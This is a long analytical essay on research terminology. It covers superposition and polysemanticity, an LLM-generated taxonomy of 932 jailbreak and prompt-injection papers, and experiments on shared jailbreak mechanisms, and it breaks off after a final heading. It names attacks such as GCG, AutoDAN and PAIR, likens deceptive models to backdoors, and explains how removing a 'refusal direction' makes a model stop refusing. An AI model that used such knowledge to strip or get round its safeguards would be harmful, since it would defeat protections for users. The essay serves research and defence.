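Casper was right that "polysemanticity" and "entanglement" overlap heavily, which makes them close to a jangle (two names for one thing). "Superposition" is more specific than either. Its nearest precedents are Thorpe's idea and the 2016 study of word meanings, although that study concerned the meanings of a single word rather than unrelated features sharing limited space.

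This looks more like relabeling than uncited rediscovery. In 2020, Olah and colleagues mentioned research on disentangling but cited none of it, and remarked that it tended to focus on known features in generative models. Casper thought they knew the literature, and noted that their 2022 discussion of earlier work was much more thorough. The worry was that the new terms had by then isolated one group of researchers from another.

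One reader asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points and run similar experiments. Casper did not name one, and replied that the harm was the confusion and redundant work that followed. Casper's essay also includes a narrower case with a clearer precedent. In 2022, safety researchers tried to make neurons more interpretable by having those in the same layer compete with each other. This method, known as lateral inhibition, was already an established way to reduce entanglement, and a well-known image network had used a form of it in 2012.

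### Program synthesis and trojans

Casper made a similar argument about mechanistic interpretability, the approach associated with Olah, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the workings of its parts. A researcher proposes an explanation and then tests it. Casper argued that proposing an explanation is much like writing a program that does what the network does. Computer scientists have long studied how to generate programs automatically, which they call "program synthesis", and know it is very hard for large problems. Some had also developed ways to turn neural networks into decision trees or short programs.

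One reader found the connection possible but "far from obvious", and thought calling this reinvention was much too strong. Another pointed out that the field already had its own comparison with software, in which Olah likens the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters as the program and its neurons as locations in memory. Casper answered that this was an analogy and did not supply a method. He may be right, but then his complaint is that researchers missed a chance to use a neighboring field's tools, not that they repeated its results.

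Casper also called detecting deception and detecting trojans "almost identical" technical problems. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, usually because someone tampered with the training data. A deceptive model might similarly behave well until its input contains a sign that nobody is watching. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already understood this connection.

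A reader objected that deception doesn't always make a model behave very differently, and that what counts as deceptive depends on the standards for judging the model's reasoning. This seems right, since a model that slightly slants every answer has no trigger to find. Trojans can still be useful practice targets. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons could help an auditor find what training had changed, using models with planted backdoors and models trained to misbehave in other ways.

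### Is renaming harmful?

Some of Casper's readers said that renaming is not necessarily bad. One argued that people never see every consequence of what they know, so an old idea in a new form can lead them to new conclusions. This reader added that rebuilding a method can teach people more than using a finished one. Casper agreed that this can happen but saw no sign of it in these cases. Another reader said that different names can reflect real differences of interpretation, and that almost any paper can look unoriginal in hindsight.

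A missing citation can look like a rediscovery even when the researchers knew the earlier work and forgot to cite it. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. A reader suggested that it duplicated research on "causal abstraction" by Geiger, Icard and Potts. One of the method's developers replied that they had known that research well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

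### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The divide also gave "mechanistic interpretability" too many meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four in *Mechanistic?*. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. Recording which neurons are active when a model reads past-tense verbs, for example, is mechanistic only in the looser sense, because it doesn't involve intervening to test what those neurons cause. The other two meanings are cultural. One covers whatever a particular community produces, and the other covers all interpretability research.

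Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, or groups of connected neurons, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Studying circuits was new in computer vision. But when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of those models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the group's goals and methods directly continued this earlier work.

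The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newer one shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers didn't know it existed. Its popular guides often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. When its members started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

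Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. An influential guide by Neel Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic and the 2022 paper as not mechanistic.

Both authors had published in the older community, so they are not neutral, but they give the newer one considerable credit. The newer community discovered induction heads, pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern, whereas earlier studies had mostly described such components one at a time. It also brought the field money, students and attention, which led many NLP researchers to adopt the word "mechanistic". The word's meaning was still unsettled, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) proposed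 a new formal definition based on causal explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Second thoughts about superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped introduce "superposition" to the field, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation. The paper re-examines InceptionV1, the image-recognition network behind the original claims. The 2020 paper had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata reports never seeing another such circuit, and says that no later part of the network reads the combination. Cammarata also thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

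Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixing comes from neurons that start responding to related things as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the models, tools and standards were different. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what one counts as a single thing.

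Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist. Its activations alone make it look polysemantic, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure does not measure the share of neurons that are polysemantic, since a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

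These results don't support the old idea that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In one family of models, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest to 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell. A neuron can have one job while each concept depends on many neurons, so "distributed" may still be a good description even if "superposition" is not. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* uses the older word, "distributed", in presenting evidence that neurons are a poor guide to how AlexNet, an early image network, works.

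Other researchers are not persuaded, or think superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind causal abstraction, reportedly considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Cammarata's own colleagues are also more cautious. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that the label can depend on what one treats as a single concept.

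### Whether the new words helped

"Superposition" was useful partly because it implied a testable prediction, that a network with too few neurons would pack unrelated things together. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones instead had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. "Entanglement" implies no such prediction, so the experiment could not have counted against it. The case for "polysemanticity" is weaker, although the term at least specifies that the mixing occurs in a single neuron.

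The separate vocabulary may have delayed the use of older methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Mechanistic interpretability researchers took up the technique widely in 2023. The 2016 study of ambiguous words had already used a related technique to separate their meanings, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list work on sparse encodings by NLP researchers from 2018 onwards. A common name might have shortened the delay, but language models also changed a great deal in those years, so the effect of the vocabulary can't be isolated.

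More reading would probably not have prevented the mistake that Cammarata describes. Earlier researchers also held that concepts need not correspond to individual neurons, so reading their work would have made the car and dog circuit seem more plausible. The claim needed a second example, and Cammarata knows of no published one.

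## Names and novelty claims in 932 papers

Estimating how common repetition is requires a large set of papers that nobody picked for being original or unoriginal. The closest available is the collection Iyer and colleagues analyzed in May 2026. They mainly wanted to find out which attacks the standard benchmarks leave out, so they had to list the attacks in 932 papers, decide which names meant the same thing, and record which papers claimed to have invented something.

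### How a language model read the papers

The papers date from January 2023 to April 2026 and come from Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, an online collection of research summaries. Iyer and colleagues gave each paper to Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and told it to list every specific attack that works on a finished model. Their instructions excluded defenses, tampering with training data, and umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks". For each attack, Gemini recorded a name, a description and an example. It also recorded whether the paper presented the attack as its own and, if not, which source it credited.

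Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers, and no qualifying attacks in the other 69. Iyer and colleagues then merged the names by ignoring capitalization, dropping abbreviations in parentheses, and combining known aliases. For the aliases, they made more than 50 clusters by hand and added rules to avoid merging GCG into a general term like "gradient-based". This left 2,521 groups.

These groups correspond more closely to names than to mechanisms. If two papers describe the same trick under unrelated names, the trick gets two groups unless someone has written a rule to join them. Iyer and colleagues accept this and treat the number of categories in their taxonomy as a better guide to how many different attacks exist.

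The researchers designed the taxonomy's 507 narrow categories, and software assigned the groups to them. Few groups could be matched by name, since only 2.1% had the same name as a category and another 2.7% had a similar one. Gemini classified the remaining 95.2% from their descriptions, with instructions to sort them by mechanism. In total, 2,360 groups fell into 401 of the categories, and the researchers discarded the other 161 groups. The 106 empty categories are placeholders for attacks that the researchers knew of from elsewhere or thought possible, such as an injection hidden in a calendar invitation.

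Several human checks suggest that the list of attacks is fairly good. An expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. Gemini had listed 76 of them, with no false entries. The nine it missed were all obscure, even though the papers described them as fully as famous attacks that Gemini listed from the same paragraphs. This bias is a problem for studying rediscovery, because a paper that mentions an obscure attack and credits its source can show that a later claim to have invented it is false.

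Two experts also reviewed 200 of Gemini's category choices and judged 92% of them correct. In 12 of the 16 errors, Gemini chose the right branch of the taxonomy but the wrong category within it. The result depends on how strict the reviewer is. When the two experts worked separately on 115 attacks, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other 72%. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, classified the same 200 attacks and chose the same narrow category as Gemini for 63% of them.

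The credits to earlier sources are less reliable. In a sample of 100 credits, 72 were correct, 14 named the wrong source, and 14 were for attacks too generic to have a clear originator. Some of the wrong credits named the first academic paper about an attack that had begun in online communities. This mistake is easy to make, as the history of prompt injection shows.

None of these checks measured how often Gemini was right when it marked an attack as new, and it was sometimes wrong. Of the 161 discarded groups, 41 were labeled "novel", and about 15 of those were general terms such as "semantic manipulation".

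### Twenty-nine names for GCG

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, or 44% of the papers in which Gemini found attacks. AutoDAN, a method that automatically writes inconspicuous jailbreak prompts, appears under 11 names in 259 papers.

The count of 29 names for GCG doesn't show that attacks are "often rediscovered with slight variations", although Iyer and colleagues introduce it as an example of this. One paper might call the attack "GCG", another "Greedy Coordinate Gradient" and another a "universal adversarial suffix", and all three might cite Zou and colleagues. An attack that hundreds of papers mention is also one of the least likely to be reinvented by accident. The names are mostly evidence of loose terminology, though they do make searching harder and inflate any count of attacks by name.

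Popular attacks also have more chances to be given new names. GCG has about one name for every 13 papers that mention it, and AutoDAN has one for every 24. An attack that appears in only two papers, under a different name in each, would be much more fragmented, but a ranking by number of names would put it near the bottom.

The category that contains GCG has 67 groups, and 27 of them are attacks that their papers presented as new. Many of the 27 are probably variants, like the momentum version of GCG, so this number can't be read as a count of errors. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing the category into attacks that work token by token, those that use the model's attention, those that change several positions at once, and those that use checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

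### What the novelty rate measures

Iyer and colleagues also report a "novelty rate" for each half-year, which is the number of attacks that papers presented as their own divided by the number of mentions of any attack. Over the whole period, the rate is 1,173 out of 6,366, or 18.4%. The last two columns below come from dividing their figures.

| Period | Papers | Mentions | Novelty claims | Novelty rate | Claims per paper | Older attacks per paper |
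|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 | 5.4 |
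| All | 863 | 6,366 | 1,173 | 18.4% | 1.4 | 6.0 |

Most of the 6,366 mentions are of existing attacks, so 18.4% is not the share of supposedly new attacks that are really new. Iyer and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they write that about a fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy".

A low novelty rate could be a good sign, because citing more of the earlier literature lowers the rate. A paper that introduces one entirely original attack and compares it with nine older ones has a novelty rate of 10%, while a paper that copies an old idea and compares it with nothing has a rate of 100%.

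The share of mentioned attacks that papers claimed as new fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024. More than half of the fall came from each paper mentioning more older attacks, and the rest from each claiming slightly fewer new ones. The fall therefore overstates any decline in new ideas. The share later rose to 20.4% because papers mentioned fewer older attacks and claimed more new ones.

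The comparison between types of attack has a similar flaw. The novelty rate is 41.5% for attacks that interfere with how a model picks its next word, and 11.0% for methods of generating attacks automatically. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that research on generation methods has moved from discovery to refinement. But GCG and AutoDAN are both generation methods, so hundreds of citations of them inflate the denominator. Dividing the novelty claims by the number of attack groups instead of mentions gives 55% for both types.

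Iyer and colleagues warn that 18.4% is only an "apparent rate", because Gemini might miss unfamiliar new attacks and so make the field look more mature than it is. They respond to this concern by noting that the rate has risen since 2024, and that papers describe their main contribution prominently, which makes it hard to miss. Both replies are reasonable, but even with perfect extraction, the rate would not measure whether the claims are true.

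### The 76 suspect entries

The best direct evidence about false claims comes from three automatic cross-checks. They turned up 33 conflicts, in which more than one paper claimed to have introduced the same attack, and 43 other suspicious claims. Iyer and colleagues reviewed all 76 by hand and removed the "novel" label from 33 of them, for these reasons:

- 15 were general terms that Gemini had wrongly marked as new attacks.
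- 9 were duplicates, because Gemini had extracted the same attack from one paper more than once.
- 5 were uncited rediscoveries.
- 4 were name collisions, in which two different methods had the same name.

In 16 more cases, they found that a group contained different methods, and they left the claims unchanged. The published breakdown therefore accounts for 49 of the 76 entries.

Most of the corrections fix mistakes by the software. Among the rest, different methods sharing a group (20 cases, including the name collisions) were four times as common as rediscoveries. In this sample, when a new paper used a familiar name, it was more often because two groups of researchers had chosen similar names for different things than because the paper repeated earlier work. The sample is small and unusual, though, since it contains only claims that a computer had already flagged as suspicious.

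### Between 0.4% and 66%

The checks found five rediscoveries among 1,173 claims, or 0.4%. The actual rate may be higher because the checks were poorly suited to finding rediscoveries. They mainly covered rival claims within a group, and the groups depend on names. If the second team in the Footnote example had called its attack Marginalia, the attack would probably have been alone in its group, and its claim to be new would have seemed valid.

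Someone who wanted a much higher figure could use the categories instead. Suppose that each category is a single mechanism. If there are N claims and M mechanisms, at most M of the claims can be the first to describe a mechanism, so the share of repeats is at least

(N − M) / N

The table of attack types lists 1,166 novelty claims, slightly fewer than the half-yearly table, and 401 categories contain attacks. If each category counts as a single attack, at least 765 of the claims, or 66%, would be repeats. The true share would be higher, because some categories contain only old attacks and the first claim in a category may repeat something from before 2023.

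The assumption is wrong, however. Sixty of the categories are catch-alls that each absorb ten or more techniques. The largest covers altered images and holds 126 groups, 40 of them presented as new. It includes images made by following gradients, images made with diffusion models (a kind of image generator), patches that cover part of a picture, and pictures of text. Nobody would call a paper on patches a repeat of a paper on pictures of text. The calculation is also very sensitive to the number of mechanisms:

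| What counts as one mechanism | Mechanisms | Minimum repeats | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each occupied cell in the broad 24-cell scheme | 19 | 1,147 | 98% |
| Each occupied narrow category | 401 | 765 | 66% |
| The same, after splitting six large catch-alls into four | 419 | 747 | 64% |
| Half of a narrow category, on average | 802 | 364 | 31% |
| About a third of a narrow category, on average | 1,166 or more | 0 | 0% |

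Splitting the six catch-all categories as Iyer and colleagues recommend barely changes the result. But if the categories contain an average of 2.9 mechanisms each, the calculation no longer proves that there is even one repeat. That average is plausible, since the occupied categories hold an average of 5.9 groups, though nobody has counted the mechanisms in them.

The taxonomy also has the opposite problem in places, where it splits one mechanism across several categories. It has 15 categories for prompt injection through different sources of data. Many of these could arguably be merged, because a model that obeys an instruction in an email makes much the same mistake as one that obeys an instruction on a web page.

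The two percentages also measure different things. The 0.4% covers only uncited rediscoveries, while the 66% includes every claim after the first in a category, even a GCG variant that credits the original.

The rate of uncited rediscovery is almost certainly above 0.4%, because the checks were unlikely to find renamed ideas. It is probably far below 66%, because papers on similar attacks often cite each other, as most of GCG's predecessors and successors do. The data do not support a more precise estimate.

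### Papers missing from the collection

A rediscovery can also go unnoticed because the collection lacks one of the papers involved. Iyer and colleagues checked for gaps using the reference list of *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an independent survey of 128 papers on agent security. The survey cites 102 papers from the preprint server that supplied the whole collection, but 76 of them were about defenses or other topics outside the database's scope. The collection included 8 of the remaining 26, or 31%. Because the sample is so small, the true coverage of papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%.

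Iyer and colleagues found that their taxonomy still covered every attack in the 18 missing papers, because other papers in the collection cited those attacks. Such citations can also help detect some rediscoveries. If a paper in the collection presents an attack as new when a missing paper introduced it, a third paper might credit the right source and expose the conflict.

The 1,173 novelty claims do not include those in the missing papers. The test also relied on papers cited by a survey, which are better known than average. A paper that nobody cites may be absent from both the collection and the taxonomy, and that is the kind of paper somebody might duplicate without knowing. The collection contains only English-language preprints, so it omits blog posts, conference talks and private reports to companies, which is where prompt injection first appeared.

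How the database chooses papers could bias the result in either direction. Promptfoo queues new papers and publishes a summary only after a person reviews and approves it, and it warns that recent papers may be missing. The collection will contain fewer repeats than the field as a whole if reviewers tend to pass over papers that add little, but it may contain more if they favor papers with a striking new name. Iyer and colleagues note that the database has no published criteria for inclusion, so the direction of any bias is hard to tell.

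The collection leans heavily towards recent work, with 305 papers from 2026 and only three from the first half of 2023. Recent papers have more earlier work to repeat, but other researchers have had less time to notice and point out the repetition.

### How other taxonomies draw the lines

Other researchers have sorted the same literature differently, and their categories would produce different counts of repeated ideas. Their taxonomies organize attacks and are not meant to check who had each idea first.

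*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects 272 studies on jailbreaks and defenses in a list last updated in May 2026. It sorts jailbreak techniques into 22 subcategories, while Iyer and colleagues have 316 categories for jailbreaking alone. If each of the 22 were one mechanism, nearly every jailbreak paper of the past few years would repeat an earlier one.

Hong and colleagues let a method have several labels at once, arguing that choosing one dominant label would hide how methods combine. Multiple labels make recombination easier to spot. An attack that translates a request and also splits it into harmless-looking pieces would get two existing labels, which shows that the parts are old and leaves open whether the combination is new. A taxonomy with one label per attack has to file it under translation or splitting, or create a new category that makes it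 look more original than it is.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, took the opposite approach. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, require every prompt to fit exactly one category and forbid two categories from describing the same mechanism. They revised their scheme until it met both rules. They also checked eight earlier frameworks against six requirements, including these two, and none met all six.

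Maple and colleagues' scheme has four main branches. Prompts can alter the wording of a request, encode it, openly tell the model to ignore its rules, or arrange pieces of text so that together they have a harmful effect. They searched for literature from 2015 onwards, so they were more likely to notice predecessors from before chatbots. But they leave out prompts that combine several techniques when no one technique dominates, so many recombinations have no place in the scheme yet. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) later chose twelve attacks to represent the categories in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, and did not try to cover every variant.

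The strictest rule about names comes from research on agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) screened 186 sources, kept 98, and identified 284 separate attacks in eight classes. It counts two descriptions as separate attacks if the mechanism differs, or if another difference, such as in the attacker's access or the trigger, makes the attack a different process. Differences in terminology, wording, target model or the attacker's goal are not enough on their own.

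By this rule, malicious instructions in web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs count as one attack if they all exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Iyer and colleagues instead divide injected text into 15 categories by where it comes from. Yet the stricter rule did not produce a noticeably shorter list relative to the number of sources. Truong-Le and colleagues found 2.9 attacks per source, and Iyer and colleagues have 2.9 groups per paper. This may well be a coincidence, since the two projects cover different material, and Truong-Le and colleagues also divide attacks in ways that Iyer and colleagues do not.

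*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) applies a taxonomy of seven families to jailbreak attempts from an organized challenge. One family, which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51% of the conversations. This repetition is unsurprising, because attackers have no reason to avoid a method that works. Another family is called "data poisoning", which is a jingle (the same name used for different things), since most security researchers use that term for tampering with training data.

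The taxonomies even disagree about where to put the meaningless strings that GCG produces.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Place for an optimized string like GCG's |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 932 papers | Methods of generating attacks; also obfuscation, in their other scheme |
| Hong and colleagues | 272 studies | Additions to the start or end of a prompt, found with access to the model's internals |
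| Maple and colleagues | Single-message jailbreaks from papers and practitioners | Altered wording, together with typos and synonyms |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 98 sources on agents | Excluded, unless the string makes an agent take some action |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Conversations from a jailbreaking challenge | A separate label for automatic attacks, outside the seven families |

If a new attack used a different search to produce strings similar to GCG's, some of these schemes would group it with GCG and another would group it with typing errors. A repetition rate calculated under one scheme would therefore not apply to the others.

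### A study that could narrow the range

A better estimate would start from individual claims rather than categories. Iyer and colleagues have published all 6,366 records, each listing the source paper and whether Gemini marked the attack as new, so a researcher could draw a random sample of 300 of the 1,173 claims. The researcher would first need to check that each paper makes the claim, then rewrite each attack as a short description without its name, saying what the attacker changes, what access the attacker needs, and why the attack is supposed to work.

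Two people would separately search for earlier versions of each attack. Besides papers on language models, they would search older research on adversarial examples, work on ordinary computer security, blogs, and forums. Two experts would then compare each pair of descriptions without knowing which came first, using a definition of "same mechanism" agreed in advance. Finally, someone would check the dates and citations and assign each match to one of the six kinds of repetition. Papers that appeared within, say, three months of each other could count as simultaneous discoveries.

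If 60 of the 300 claims turned out to be uncited rediscoveries, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The resulting range would be much narrower than 0.4% to 66%. The margin covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for rediscoveries that both searchers missed.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution would help here. Suppose one searcher finds earlier versions of 40 attacks, the other finds earlier versions of 30, and 20 attacks are on both lists. The second searcher has found half of the first searcher's 40, so that searcher probably finds about half of all repeats. The estimated total is then

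40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the searchers found 50, so about 10 would remain undiscovered. The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both searchers studied machine learning, they might overlook the same 1990s paper on network security, and the estimate would be too low. Choosing searchers from different fields would reduce this problem. Slipping known cases into the sample, such as the paragraph from 2013 that anticipated HotFlip, would also help by showing how many the searchers catch.

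A smaller pilot could look for repeats only within the six large catch-all categories, which together contain 179 attacks that papers presented as new. Comparing every pair within each category would take 2,832 comparisons, compared with about 687,000 for every pair among the 1,173 claims. The pilot would miss attacks that repeat an idea from another category or from outside the collection. But it would show how many distinct mechanisms there are among the 40 supposedly new attacks on images, and the 66% figure depends most on that number.

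## Experiments on whether differently named attacks work alike

Researchers can test whether two attacks share a mechanism by checking whether both change a model's activations in the same way, and whether a fix learned from one stops the other. Written descriptions of the attacks may not be enough to tell. The results so far seem to conflict. Two studies report a mechanism common to many jailbreaks, and another reports that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

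### How to compare attacks inside a model

At each token, a model's residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. To study an attack A, they run the same harmful requests with and without it, record the activations h at one layer and one token, and average the difference:

v_A = average of [h(request with attack) − h(request alone)]

This vector is the attack's shift. Researchers usually compare two shifts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the shifts point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

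Subtraction can also produce a direction for a concept. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, and called the result the refusal direction. When they removed this direction from the model's activations, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

Similar shifts could be a coincidence, so researchers also use steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting one as it runs. If subtracting the shift of one attack stops another, the two may work in a similar way. Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations whether an attack will succeed. If a probe also works on an attack that wasn't in its training data, the attacks probably share the features it uses.

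### Signs of a common mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They used seven open models, but their main results come from four that were fairly easy to jailbreak: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The shifts of successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Two control vectors were much less similar to these shifts. One came from translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness.

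The researchers then took 20 successful examples of each attack and subtracted the various attacks' shifts, one at a time. This reduced the success rate from 100% to an average between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. On the three models where GCG worked well enough to test, subtracting its shift stopped every example, although GCG's strings are gibberish and most of the other attacks are readable.

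Ball and colleagues suspected that the attacks make the model represent a request as less harmful. They computed a direction for harmfulness and removed it from each shift, which made the shifts much worse at stopping attacks. On Vicuna 13B, for instance, the share of attacks that still succeeded rose from 2% to 48%. But on MPT it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, and the shifts remained nearly as similar to each other as before. The attacks that reduced the harmfulness signal most were not the most successful, either. A weaker harmfulness signal is therefore probably an important part of what the attacks share, but not all of it.

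In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that attacks share a "universal mechanism". They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B against GCG, AutoDAN, a set of handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. All four moved activations away from Arditi's direction, which the paper calls the refusal feature.

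They then let each attack run but reset this one feature to its usual value for harmful requests. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the usual value, the new activation is

h′ = h − (r · h)r + cr

Restoring only the component along the refusal direction r effectively disabled all four attacks. This is more precise than subtracting a whole shift, but it has a similar weakness. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so restoring it might stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

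Yu and colleagues also built a defense by removing the feature while training models to refuse harmful requests, so that the models had to rely on other signs of harm. GCG's success rate against Gemma fell from 61.4% to 11.6%, whereas ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it only to 54.7%. This is good evidence that the feature matters to GCG. For the handwritten jailbreaks, both kinds of training reduced success against Gemma from 26.2% to 9.9%, so removing the feature gave no extra protection. Some GCG strings still worked against the retrained Llama model, often by getting it to answer in Italian or slang. Four attacks are too few to support the word "universal", and elsewhere the paper says "most".

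The two studies may have found partly the same thing under different names, because Ball's "harmfulness" vector and Yu's "refusal feature" both come from subtracting activations for harmless requests from activations for harmful ones.

### Evidence for separate features

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model would comply. When the training and test data included the same attacks, the probes were at least 70% accurate, and more than 80% accurate on three of the models.

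The researchers then retrained the probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful attacks. Average accuracy on the omitted attack ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with about 50% for guessing. It exceeded 65% only for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit "distinct, non-overlapping" features.

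They also used the probes to steer the models on 100 harmful requests. The best type of probe could raise average compliance from 21% to 41%, or reduce it to about 5%, so the probes had found features that affect behavior. But these requests contained no jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that each jailbreak uses its own features.

A probe can also fail on a new attack because it learned a shortcut. The attacks' success rates varied widely. On Ministral, one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median success rate was 26%. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing which attack a prompt used, which would not help with an unfamiliar one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect harm and found that it was better at telling apart two harmless collections of text. It scored 0.866 on that task and 0.643 on separating harmful from harmless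 requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect. They found that simple probes do not reliably detect such features, which is a weaker result than the phrase "non-overlapping" suggests.

### Why the studies disagree

Ball's and Kirch's groups both drew on the same 2023 collection of attacks by Alexander Wei and colleagues, so the choice of attacks is probably not the main reason. The models may matter more. Kirch's models were mostly newer and harder to jailbreak, and the median attack succeeded no more than 10% of the time on four of the five. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time, which left few successful attempts to learn from.

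The studies also made different comparisons. Ball's group compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch's compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every attack, even a failed one, reduces the harmfulness signal, the reduction will show up clearly in the first comparison but won't help distinguish successes from failures in the second.

A simple example shows how both groups could be right. Suppose attack A shifts activations by s + a and attack B shifts them by s + b. The part s is common to both, while a and b are peculiar to each attack. If the three parts are equally long and at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two shifts is

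|s|² / (|s|² + |a|²) = 1/2

This is close to the averages that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting A's shift from a prompt that uses B leaves

(s + b) − (s + a) = b − a

Removing the common part, s, will make attack B fail if B needs it, and the two attacks will then seem to work alike. But a probe trained on attack A may have learned to detect a, the part found only in A, in which case it will miss B and the attacks will seem to work differently.

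Researchers disagree on whether a similarity of about 0.5 is high. Ball and colleagues called their range of 0.49 to 0.66 "moderate-to-high". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime and declining to answer an incomplete question. They called these directions "substantially dissimilar".

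Steering results from Joad and colleagues also give reason for caution about Ball's method. Adding any of 11 different directions made models refuse at much the same rate, so two vectors can have the same effect on behavior without representing the same thing. Removing directions was more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. It found regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that controlled refusal.

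### The same effect by different routes

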